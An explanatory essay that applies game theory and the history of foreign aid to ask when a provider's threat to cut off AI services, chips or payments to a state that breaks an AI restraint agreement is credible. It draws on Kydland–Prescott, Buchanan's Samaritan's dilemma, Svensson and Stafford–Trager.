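# Credibility of threats to revoke benefits when revocation is costly to the provider

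## What makes a threat to withdraw a benefit believable?

A conditional benefit is a payment, service or privilege that one party supplies for as long as another keeps a promise. Governments have long attached conditions to foreign aid, trade access and military assistance. Several researchers now propose a similar bargain for artificial intelligence, in which a state would receive AI services, computer chips or money for not developing frontier AI (general-purpose systems at the forefront of capability). The benefit compensates the state for what it gives up, and the prospect of losing the benefit gives it a reason to keep its promise. This incentive depends on the supplier's willingness to stop. A supplier that stops can lose revenue, an ally or its reputation for reliability, and a state that knows this may conclude that it will keep receiving the benefit whatever it does.

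From here on, the provider is the state or company that supplies the benefit and could withdraw it. The recipient is the state that receives the benefit in return for restraint, meaning it keeps its promise not to develop frontier AI. Breakout is the open abandonment of restraint, and a cutoff is the provider's withdrawal of the benefit after a breach. A threat is credible if the provider would want to carry it out after a breach. A solemn announcement therefore adds no credibility unless it changes what the provider would later want to do.

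### The bargain in proposals for AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes what states might share and why. States could share the resources for building AI systems (computing power, data, skilled people), access to finished systems, or a portion of the money that AI earns. Much of the paper concerns economic development and the ability of poorer countries to shape their own technology. But leading AI states could also use these benefits strategically, by making access conditional on joining international agreements that reduce the risks of AI.

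Dennis and colleagues apply the same logic to races between states. A country that fears falling behind may pursue risky AI development, and a promised share of the leader's gains reduces what it would lose by falling behind. If the promise is credible, they argue, the country may gain more by reducing its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a race it could lose.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) outlines a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate export controls and other tools to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Recipient states could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training and cash. A member that failed to comply would risk being expelled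 and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software. Regulating frontier development is a lighter demand than giving it up, but the penalty has the same form.

Other proposals also exclude states from supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes a plan for an international organisation that would certify states only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states.

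Dennis and colleagues worry about broken commitments, but mainly about commitments to pay. They write that leading states could renege and leave a country that had planned on the benefits more vulnerable than before. They point to the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7 percent of national income, which only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded in 2023. They treat withdrawal chiefly as a means of coercion. A country that relies on foreign AI for growth and public services would have reason to fear a threat to revoke access if it refused certain policies, but only if it expects the provider to carry out the threat.

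### Being able to cut off and wanting to

A provider can credibly threaten to withdraw only what it still controls. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers and gives customers access over the internet can switch it off quickly, as Anthropic did in 2026. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company had released three days earlier. The order required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the cutoff, recorded that Fable 5 stopped responding at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

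This is good evidence of ability but little evidence of willingness, because Anthropic acted under a government order. That order followed a report that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, not a customer state's breach of an agreement. The suspension also went well beyond the order, since it cut off American users too. Excluding a whole country is more familiar. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria off the list of places where they offered their main AI services.

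Some benefits are harder to take back than others. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible. Chips that a provider has already delivered sit in the recipient's data centres, and O'Keefe warns that a recipient could defect from the agreement and keep both the computing hardware and the model weights. Rented cloud computing power is much easier to take back, since the provider can scale it up or down or withdraw it. With cash, a provider can stop future instalments but will rarely recover those already paid.

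A provider that wants to be able to cut off access can host its models instead of publishing the weights, and offer cloud access to chips instead of exporting them. These choices determine whether it can carry out a cutoff, but even a provider that can do so reliably may prefer not to. Willingness is the harder part of the problem, and the rest of the analysis assumes the provider is able to act.

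### A worked example

The following example is invented. Its numbers have no empirical basis and serve only to make the reasoning easy to check.

The provider announces that it will supply a benefit if the recipient shows restraint and cut it off after a breakout. The recipient then chooses restraint or breakout, and the provider sees the choice and decides whether to supply the benefit or cut it off. Supplying earns the provider a profit of 2, and the recipient's restraint is worth 5 to the provider's security. If the provider cuts off the benefit, it loses the profit and a further 1, for instance through a damaged alliance. The recipient values the benefit at 4 and gains 3 from breakout.

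| Recipient's choice | Provider's response | Provider's payoff | Recipient's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Supply | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 |
| Breakout | Supply | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Breakout | Cutoff | −1 | 3 |
| Restraint | Cutoff | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. If the recipient has broken out, the provider gets 2 by continuing to supply and −1 by cutting off, so it continues. The 5 units of security do not affect this choice, because the breakout has destroyed them and a cutoff would not restore them. A cutoff would reduce the provider's payoff by 3, the lost profit of 2 plus a further cost of 1.

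The recipient can work all this out in advance. It can also see that the provider would supply the benefit after restraint, since supplying would give the provider 7 and withholding would give it 4. The recipient therefore expects the benefit either way. It would get 4 from restraint and 7 from breakout, so it breaks out, and the provider ends up with 2.

If the recipient had believed the threat, it would have compared a payoff of 4 for restraint with 3 for breakout and kept its promise. The provider would then have received 7 without having to cut anyone off. A credible threat is so valuable to the provider because the provider suffers the losses from a cutoff only when deterrence fails.

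If the recipient thinks a cutoff has probability *q*, breakout is worth 7 − 4*q* to it on average, which is less than the 4 it gets without breakout only when *q* is greater than three-quarters. In general, the probability must exceed the gain from breakout divided by the value of the benefit, so a more valuable benefit deters at a lower probability. Even a recipient certain of being cut off may choose breakout if it can replace part of the benefit. O'Keefe expects that his coalition may have to compete with Chinese offers of technological aid. If such an offer replaced 2 of the recipient's 4 units after a cutoff, breakout would bring 5, still more than the 4 it gets without breakout.

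The provider prefers supplying to cutting off by 3 units, whether the recipient has broken out or shown restraint. This preference makes its promise to supply credible, but it also means its threat to stop is not credible. If the provider instead supplied the benefit at a large enough loss, it would gladly stop after a breach, but it would also be tempted to stop supplying a recipient that had kept its word, which is the danger of reneging that Dennis and colleagues describe.

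### Subgame perfection

The threat fails even though the announced plan is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If the provider will cut off the benefit after a breakout, the recipient does best to show restraint. If the recipient shows restraint, the provider gets 7, its highest possible payoff. Planning to cut off the benefit doesn't lower that payoff, because the provider never has to carry out the threat.

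The weakness lies in a branch of the game that the players never reach, where the provider plans to cut off supply after a breakout but would not actually do so. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, that rules out such plans. A subgame is the rest of the game from a given decision onwards. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player could do better at any point by changing only its own strategy, even after a breach. In the example, the only decision left after a breakout is the provider's, and it does better by supplying than by cutting off. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore the one in which the provider always supplies and the recipient breaks out.

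The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, explains that this requirement means everyone's expectations must match how the players will behave later, whatever they choose today. In games with a definite end, working backwards from the last decision finds the solution, as above.

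The conclusion depends on the payoffs in the table. A government that cared about punishing a breach for its own sake, or that feared what other recipients would learn from its leniency, would assign a different payoff to the cutoff, and the threat might then be credible. Someone who believes that a real provider would cut off a recipient has to identify which payoff is wrong.

### Time inconsistency

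The provider faces what economists call time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best when announced is no longer best when it must be carried out. Before the recipient chooses, a plan to cut off the benefit after a breakout is worth 7 to the provider if the recipient believes it, and a plan to supply the benefit regardless is worth 2. After a breakout, the same two plans are worth −1 and 2. The ranking reverses because the recipient has already chosen, so the threat can no longer influence that choice. The provider's values have not changed, and it has learned nothing it could not have foreseen.

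*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic statement of why such threats can fail, and one of its examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are built, the best course is to protect them with costly dams and levees. A government might announce that it will build no defences, and people would stay away if they believed it. But each person knows that once enough houses are there, the government will find protection worthwhile. So people build, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

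Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best available choice given everything that people have already done, with later policies chosen in the same way. In a model with two periods they compare this with the best plan that a government could have fixed at the start. The two differ by one term:

(effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions) × (effect of those earlier decisions on the government's objective)

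A government that decides afresh in the second period leaves this product out, because the earlier decisions have already been made. Deciding afresh does as well as the original plan only when one of the two factors is zero. Neither is zero in the invented example, because the recipient's choice depends on the cutoff the recipient expects, and that choice is worth 5 to the provider.

The flood-plain government's problem can arise even when the government is far-sighted and shares its citizens' goals. Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who weighs the whole future at every step, and they write that the poor result "is not due to myopia". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that the problem arises even when government and citizens want the same things. The parties to an AI bargain want different things, but removing that conflict would not by itself make a costly threat believable.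 Making the provider more far-sighted would not help either if the game ended after one round.

Promises can have this defect too, as Kydland and Prescott show with the example of patents. A patent rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invest. Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously recommend such a policy. With patents, people generally recognize that the reward has to be judged as a rule, by its effect on people who have yet to decide whether to invest.

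The remedy they mention for the flood plain is a law against building, which takes the choice away from people who would otherwise exploit the government's later generosity. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent, since no authority above states can forbid a breakout the way a government forbids construction, and Dennis and colleagues note that international commitments often lack robust enforcement. The provider would instead have to bind itself with a commitment device that makes the cutoff automatic or penalizes leniency. Foreign aid donors have struggled with a similar problem, the Samaritan's dilemma, in which concern for the recipient leads donors to keep helping after misconduct.

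The provider may also have a reason to carry out its threat that the one-round game above leaves out. An AI agreement would run for years, and a provider that gives way now may later face the same recipient, or others who were watching. Economists compare a loss now with a gain later by using a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. At a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 2 next year is worth 1.8 today.

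## When does a cutoff hurt the provider?

In the worked example, the provider loses 3 units from a cutoff, 2 of them in profit. Real providers face more kinds of loss, which fall on different people and last for different lengths of time. The provider should count only the losses that the cutoff adds, not money it spent before the breach, since continuing to supply will not bring that money back.

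Eaton and Engers (1994) rely on this distinction in *Threats and Promises*. In their model, a government tries to stop another country from polluting by rewarding restraint or punishing pollution. Punishment is expensive, but the government pays for it in advance, as it would for a military, so carrying it out once the other country pollutes costs nothing more. Eaton and Engers call such a threat "weakly credible" because the government then has no reason either to punish or to refrain. A provider of AI services is in a harder position because it bears most of its costs only when it stops supplying.

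### What the provider can lose

| Loss | Who bears it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | The supplying company and its owners, and its government through lower tax receipts | As long as the cutoff, unless other customers take up the capacity |
| Stranded investment | Whoever financed equipment meant for the recipient | The money is spent once, but the shortfall continues until the equipment finds another use |
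| Damage to an alliance | The provider's government | Often longer than the cutoff |
| Retaliation | Whichever companies or citizens the recipient chooses to hurt | Once for a seizure of property, continuing for a tariff |
| Harm to people the provider cares about | The recipient's residents, and the provider as far as it cares about them | Until service resumes or people find a substitute |
| Other customers' fear of being next | The supplying company, and perhaps others from the same country | As long as customers remember and keep looking for alternatives |

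The size of the provider's loss depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose the provider would have earned a profit of 2 every year indefinitely, and its discount factor is 0.9. A permanent cutoff then forfeits 2 now, 1.8 for next year, 1.62 for the year after and so on, for a total of 20. A one-time loss of 1 remains 1. The provider therefore loses far less by suspending a service for a year than by ending it, but a suspension also takes less away from the recipient.

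Profit and stranded investment overlap, so it is easy to count the same money twice. Suppose the provider built a data centre to serve the recipient. Each period it receives 6, spends 1 on running the centre and repays 3 on the loan that financed it, leaving a profit of 2. If it cuts off the recipient and the centre stands idle, it saves only the running cost, for a net loss of 5. If a new customer pays just enough to cover the loan and the running cost, the provider loses 2, as the worked example assumes. If the new customer pays the full 6, it loses nothing. A provider therefore weakens its threat by building for one recipient, but may lose little from a cutoff if other customers are waiting.

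Losses outside the contract are harder to estimate. An ally that loses a service may share less intelligence or refuse the use of a military base, and restoring the service may not repair the relationship at once. A recipient that retaliates can also choose its target, which may be an exporter with no connection to AI. But retaliation can hurt the recipient too, so the provider has to judge whether the threat to retaliate is credible. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefits to secure agreements, raises the extreme possibility that China might attack American data centres pre-emptively if it feared that the United States would break an agreement and keep sole control of a powerful technology.

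Harm to the recipient's residents deters the provider only as far as the provider cares about them. If hospitals depend on the service, a cutoff could injure patients who had no part in the breakout. A government that would find this intolerable has a reason not to cut off the service, even if it would lose no money by doing so.

How much other customers worry will depend on why the provider acted. When a cutoff follows a breach of published terms, customers who keep those terms learn little about their own risk. A sudden or unexplained cutoff is more alarming. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected users who had broken no agreement and gave them some reason to want a second supplier. Other recipients might also learn from a cutoff that the provider means what it says. The one-round example leaves out this possible gain.

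These losses affect the decision only if whoever makes it takes them into account. A company that decides for itself will consider its lost profit but may ignore the damage to its government's alliances. A government that decides on the company's behalf may do the opposite. In the example, a government that ignored the company's profit would still lose 1 by cutting off the recipient, so it would continue to supply.

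### Sales and gifts

The provider in the worked example sells at a profit, so its promise is credible but its threat is not. Suppose instead that the provider gives the benefit away and loses 2 by doing so, with everything else unchanged. After a breakout, it gets −2 if it continues the gift and −1 if it stops, so its threat to stop is credible. After restraint, it gets 5 − 2 = 3 if it makes the gift and 5 − 1 = 4 if it withholds it, so its promise is not credible. A recipient that foresees this breaks out, because it expects 3 from breakout and 0 from restraint.

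The conflict between the two commitments is general in this one-round setting. Let *s* be the provider's profit from supplying, which is negative for a gift, and let *k* be the further cost of stopping. Whatever the recipient has done, supplying is better for the provider than stopping by *s* + *k*. The promise to supply is credible only if this sum is positive, and the threat to stop is credible only if it is negative. If the sum is zero, the provider is indifferent, and both commitments are weakly credible in Eaton and Engers's sense.

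Giving a benefit away does not by itself make the threat to revoke it credible. If a gift costs the provider 0.5 but the provider would lose 1 by stopping, it is still 0.5 better off giving. Cutting off inexpensive help to a valued ally can therefore hurt the provider, just as ending a profitable sale would. The same is true of a gift from a donor that cares about the recipient, because the donor also benefits from giving.

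Eaton and Engers assume that the government will pay any reward it has offered. They suggest that it might do so because it deals with many countries and wants a reputation for honesty, or because it has placed the money in escrow with a third party, which pays the other country for restraint and returns the money if the country pollutes. Without some such support, the other country may doubt that the government will pay the reward, just as it may have doubted that the government would carry out a threat.

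### Making it costly to supply a violator

Both commitments can hold if the provider's preference changes with the recipient's conduct. In the earlier sale at a profit of 2, if supplying a recipient after a breakout does the provider harm worth 4, continuing to supply gives 2 − 4 = −2, which is worse than the −1 from a cutoff. If the recipient shows restraint, the payoffs are unchanged and the provider still prefers to supply. The recipient has reason to believe the threat, so it keeps its promise.

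| Arrangement | After restraint: supply or withhold | After breakout: supply or cut off | What is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at a profit of 2 | 7 or 4 | 2 or −1 | The promise |
| Gift at a cost of 2 | 3 or 4 | −2 or −1 | The threat |
| Sale at a profit of 2, with harm of 4 from supplying a violator | 7 or 4 | −2 or −1 | Both |

The provider will stop supplying only if the harm exceeds its total loss from a cutoff, which is 3 here. It would tolerate harm of 2.5 and keep supplying.

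Continuing to supply a violator can also hurt the provider. A recipient that has begun a frontier AI project could use rented chips to train its models, or a coding assistant to speed up its research, so each further month of supply would help build what the agreement was meant to prevent. If a statute forbids supply to violators, a company that continues also risks fines or prosecution, though the statute will constrain a government less if that government can waive it.

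A service that is dangerous in a violator's hands is also risky to supply before any violation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes "benefit-sharing", which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from "power-sharing", which strengthens the recipient significantly. Power-sharing gives the provider a better reason to cut off supply after a breakout, but by then the recipient may already have learned a lot. If earlier supply has raised the recipient's gain from breakout to 5 from 3, it will prefer breakout to restraint, which gives it 4, even when it is certain of a cutoff. The same problem arises with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model the transfer of such technologies from a leading country to a lagging one in a world where weak international institutions give countries a reason to arm.

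Nuclear power offers some historical evidence. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford and Trager named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, cites studies that found states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. It also cites Rebecca Gibbons's finding that, after India's 1974 nuclear explosion exposed the danger, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Suppliers had evidently come to see unconditional supply as harmful to themselves.

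Scholars disagree about how far the treaty was a bargain. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer of help was essential to winning over the states that would have to give up the option of a bomb. Both claims can be true, but a state that can get the benefit without joining has less to lose by staying out.

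### A leader that shares technology with a laggard

Stafford and Trager use the nuclear case to illustrate a formal model of AI competition between two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts ahead. A period of the game runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both states.
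3. A discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows beforehand how much knowledge this takes. The state that gets there first collects a benefit in every later period, the other pays a cost in every later period, and nobody has any further moves.
4. If the race is still open, the state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

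Knowledge also yields value in every period. The leader gets the full value of a unit that only it has, while each state gets half the value of a unit they both have. When the leader shares a unit, it therefore loses half the unit's value in every later period, and the laggard gives nothing in return, so the unit is a gift in the terms used above.

The two states can avoid a race if the laggard does no research and the leader shares one older unit of knowledge whenever it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either state breaks this arrangement, both go back to racing permanently, although a state that falls too far behind may drop out. Game theorists call this punishment a grim trigger. While the arrangement lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because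 only one of them does research.

The leader has little trouble stopping its sharing once the laggard cheats, because sharing with a rival in the race would give away part of the leader's advantage and raise the rival's chance of winning. The leader's promise to keep sharing with an honest laggard is harder to believe and depends on the laggard's threat to resume racing.

A threat to race must also be credible, because a race endangers whoever starts it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of progress in safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so a firm can credibly threaten to race if its rival does. At high risk, racing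 is no longer an equilibrium, so a threat to race forever is not credible, but the firms then have their own reasons to hold back. The model can support the credibility of a threat to race, but it does not cover threats to withdraw a benefit, because neither firm supplies the other with anything.

### Why sharing can work where payments fail

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader that pays the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment works only if someone can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail, because the leader continues its research while the laggard does none, and the gap widens with each discovery the leader makes. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would not race even without payment, and the leader can then stop paying at no risk.

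The laggard can anticipate this, so it will want to resume research shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting this, will stop paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to resume earlier still. This reasoning can repeat back to the start, so that the two never make an agreement. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by holding the gap between them constant, which keeps the laggard's threat to resume research credible.

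Sharing's advantage over payments depends on discoveries coming quickly while transformative AI is probably still far away. If discoveries are rare enough, the laggard can expect many payments before the leader loses interest, so it may accept the money. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments work and sharing does not. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that advanced AI might let a state that is pulling far ahead abandon almost all its commitments with little harm to itself.

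### When the gap is too small or too large

A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to cooperate and the leader less willing. A laggard close behind is reluctant to give up because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader far ahead sees little point in sharing because it expects to win anyway. In one case that Stafford and Trager plot, both states are willing to cooperate only when the leader is exactly two units ahead. The laggard would rather race when the gap is one unit, and the leader would rather race when it is three or more.

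In this case, research produces a discovery with probability 0.4 in each period, and each discovery has a one in ten chance of being transformative AI. If only the leader did research, the breakthrough would take 25 periods on average. A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9, and sharing one lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Cooperation is possible here because the stakes are high. If the loser lost only 1, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would not fear a race enough to share at any gap.

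The gap of two is in abstract units and doesn't correspond to any real-world measurement. With other parameter values, the workable range is wider or disappears. When everyday AI advances bring only small benefits, a large enough gap always prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts a bargain or gives up on its own. When those benefits are very large, both states race at every gap.

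Stafford and Trager check whether the bargain depends on each side seeing what the other does. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, at the risk that a failure will expose it. Under some conditions it cheats and the agreement collapses, but where failures are costly or transformative AI is distant, cheating may not be worth the expense. In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it shares one unit on a fixed schedule instead of after each discovery. This can also work, although a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, which the laggard cannot distinguish from a broken promise.

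The model ends when transformative AI arrives, so it does not cover how the winner will treat the loser. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses that question by considering a leading state that tries to signal, before it gains a decisive advantage, that it will not use that advantage to violate another state's sovereignty. A lagging state that believed the signal would have less to fear from losing, and so less reason to race.

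Stafford and Trager leave out profit, which is the more serious omission for studying a cutoff that hurts the provider. In their model, the leader earns nothing from supplying the laggard and benefits only by avoiding a race. They mention in a footnote that a leader could let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works, for instance through an API, which lets customers' software use a model on the provider's computers. They do not model this arrangement, though it is close to what AI companies sell.

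Paid access of this kind would change both commitments. The laggard would gain no knowledge of how to build the technology, so it could fall behind as it does when it takes money, and its threat to race would weaken. The leader might still keep its promise, because it profits from every sale. But if a laggard far behind resumed its research, the leader would have to give up that profit to punish a rival that posed little threat. It would cut off access only if continuing to sell helped the laggard's research enough, or caused the leader enough legal or political trouble, to outweigh everything the leader would lose by stopping.

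## Why do aid donors keep paying after their conditions are broken?

Aid donors have often paid governments that ignored their conditions, even though a donor saves money by stopping, which should make its threat to stop easier to believe than a profitable seller's. From about 1980, the World Bank and other donors lent money for "structural adjustment", a package of economic reforms such as smaller budget deficits and fewer controls on prices and trade. The economist Paul Collier wrote in 1997 that Kenya had sold the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in fifteen years, reversing it each time after the money arrived.

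Economists have offered several explanations, only some of which would also apply to a provider of AI services. The best known is that donors care about the people they help and find it too painful to stop paying.

### Buchanan's Samaritan

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan decides whether to help someone in need, and that person decides how much to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs, shown below with the Samaritan's first. They are rankings from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), so only their order matters.

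| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, because helping raises its payoff from 2 to 4 if the recipient works more and from 1 to 3 if the recipient works less. The recipient can see this and, being sure of help, prefers to work less. The Samaritan therefore ends up with its second-best outcome, helping someone who works less. Sescon finds the same result whoever moves first.

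Buchanan called this the active case, in which the Samaritan has already made it known that they want to help. In the passive case, the recipient has to provoke the help. The Samaritan would rather not help someone who is working, but would rather help an idle person than leave them in distress. This game has two equilibria: the recipient works and gets no help, or the recipient works less and the Samaritan helps. A recipient who can stop working first, and visibly, can force the Samaritan to help. Sescon compares the Samaritan's position to that of someone facing a ransom demand.

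The passive case is worse for the provider than the worked example. A provider that sells at a profit will at least keep supplying a recipient that behaves well. A passive Samaritan pays after bad conduct and stops after good conduct, so neither its promise to keep paying nor its threat to stop is credible.

Buchanan's Samaritan need not be especially kind. A ProMarket essay on the history of the idea explains that this Samaritan gives to change the recipient's behaviour and takes no pleasure in giving for its own sake. A Samaritan who enjoyed giving enough would be content to support someone idle and would face no dilemma. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* makes a similar point with a formal model, in which altruism does not produce the dilemma unless the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return.

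Buchanan argued that the Samaritan should refuse to help, accept the distress of watching the recipient suffer, and wait for the recipient to start working. He called the willingness to do this "strategic courage" and thought that modern people had largely lost it. In *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show it.

Strategic courage works only if refusal changes the recipient's behaviour. It does in Buchanan's table, because a recipient without help gets 2 from working and 1 from not working. In the AI example, a recipient that has lost the benefit gets 3 from breakout and 0 from restraint, so revoking the benefit would hurt the provider without restoring restraint.

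### Svensson's model of aid and reform

Most aid donors help many countries at once, and money they withhold from one can go to another. This might seem to make a cutoff easier. The economist Jakob Svensson showed why it may not. Svensson (2000), in *When is foreign aid policy credible?*, studies an altruistic donor with a fixed budget and two recipient countries. The events run in this order:

1. Each government decides how much effort to put into reform. Reform is costly to the government but tends to raise the country's income.
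2. Chance events, such as a bad harvest or a fall in export prices, also affect each country's income.
3. The donor sees how the two countries have fared and divides its budget between them.

The donor's choice in the last step follows from its concern about poverty. An extra dollar does more good in a poor country than in a richer one, so a donor that values both populations equally will keep moving money towards the poorer country until the two have the same income. In symbols, the donor maximises

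*u*(*Y*<sub>A</sub> + aid to A) + *u*(*Y*<sub>B</sub> + aid to B),

where *Y* is what each country earns for itself and *u* is a function that rises more and more slowly as income grows. A donor that promised beforehand to favour reformers now does better by favouring the poor, so its policy is time-inconsistent.

An invented example shows how this weakens the incentive to reform. A donor splits 100 between countries A and B to equalise their incomes. B earns 40. A is certain to earn 40 if it reforms and 20 if it does not. The last column shows what would happen if the donor fixed equal shares in advance and kept to them.

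| | A reforms | A refuses, donor equalises | A refuses, donor keeps to equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own earnings | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Aid to A | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| A's final income | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Aid to B | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| B's final income | 90 | 80 | 90 |

If A reforms, it earns 20 more but loses 10 in aid, which goes to B because A is now less poor. A will therefore refuse any reform that costs it more than 10. It would turn down one that costs 15, for example, even though that reform would add 20 to the two countries' combined income.

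If the donor fixed equal shares in advance, A would keep the whole gain and would accept any reform that cost it less than 20. The donor would only need to stop compensating A for refusing. Penalizing a refusal would have a stronger effect. If the donor gave A only 40 after a refusal, A would end up with 60 instead of 90 and would accept any reform costing less than 30.

Once A has refused, the donor is tempted to break its word. Suppose it judges an outcome by multiplying the two incomes, which is one simple way of favouring equality. Equalising gives 80 × 80 = 6,400, and keeping to equal shares gives 70 × 90 = 6,300, so the donor equalises. But it would value incomes of 70 and 90 as highly as about 79.4 each, so keeping its word would be equivalent to losing only about 0.6 per country. Even a modest concern about future reforms could outweigh that loss.

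The size of the problem depends on how much aid there is. If the donor had only 10 to give and A refused to reform, A would end up with 30 and B with 40, because giving A the whole budget would not close the gap. If A reformed, each would have 45, so A would gain 15 from reform instead of 10. Extra recipients make the problem worse as long as the donor can still equalise incomes. With ten countries, the donor would spread the gain from A's reform over all ten, and A would keep only 2 of the 20.

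In the 1997 working-paper version, Svensson reports preliminary statistical results consistent with aid following need and recipients anticipating this. He concludes that conditions could partly solve the problem if the donor could bind itself to them, for instance by delegating the decision to someone less concerned about poverty.

Even a donor that cares about the poor has good reason to stop paying a government that steals the aid and to send the money elsewhere. Bourguignon and Platteau, in *Aid allocation with optimal monitoring*, model a donor that weighs each country's need against how well it uses aid, and that can put effort into monitoring so that more of the money reaches the poor. Sescon points out that the Samaritan's dilemma arises when help replaces the recipient's own effort, as surplus food might replace farm work, but not when help makes that effort more productive, as farm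 equipment and training might for a household with land to spare.

### Budgets, old loans and allies

Donors may also keep paying for reasons that have little to do with the poor, such as the pressure on aid agencies to spend their budgets. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, traces this pressure to voters in the donor country, who pay for the aid but cannot see its results. Politicians who want to show that they care about aid therefore point to how much they spend. An agency that leaves money unspent may get less the following year. By the time anyone evaluates a project, the officials responsible have often moved to other posts.

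Agencies also tend to commit money to a country before deciding whether to pay it out, and they usually have no other use for it once it is committed. The officials in charge therefore give up almost nothing by paying it out, while withholding it puts their future budget at risk. This is why aid can be hard to stop even though it costs the donor money.

Svensson takes his figures on such pressure from *Aid, Incentives and Sustainability* (2002), a study of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, by Gibson, Ostrom and colleagues. In many of Sida's country departments, as much as 40 percent of a year's spending fell in the last two months, compared with about 17 percent if spending had been even. Division chiefs sometimes devised their own projects at the end of the year to get money out. Only 2 percent of the staff interviewed indicated that promotion depended on how well their past projects had performed.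 These findings suggest that officials were under pressure to spend, though a late rush of payments could have other causes. They do not show that Sida paid governments that had broken its conditions.

A lender may also keep lending to protect its earlier loans. Suppose a government owes the lender 10 this year and can pay only if it receives a new loan of 8. If the lender agrees, it collects a net 2 and can keep treating the rest of the debt as sound. If it refuses, it collects nothing and may have to admit that the borrower will never repay. Economists call lending for this reason defensive lending. A donor that gives only grants has no old loans to protect, though it may still help a country repay others.

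The donor may also want something from the recipient unrelated to development, such as a military base or support against a rival. Svensson cites research suggesting that almost half of the aid from OECD countries was not guided by concern for poverty. Villanger (2003), in *Company interests and foreign aid policy*, describes how recipient governments during the Cold War could play the United States and the Soviet Union against each other by hinting that they might change sides. He quotes the State Department's description of American policy in Africa as giving enough aid to make turning to the Soviet bloc "seem less attractive".

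A donor often has several of these motives at once, and has all of them when the recipient is a poor, indebted ally. We can tell the motives apart by asking when a donor acting on each one alone would stop paying.

| Why the donor keeps paying | Whom it finds hardest to cut off | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the poor | Countries whose people would suffer most | When the money does not reach the poor, or when it can help them another way |
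| Pressure to spend the budget | Any country to which it has committed money | When it can easily spend the money elsewhere |
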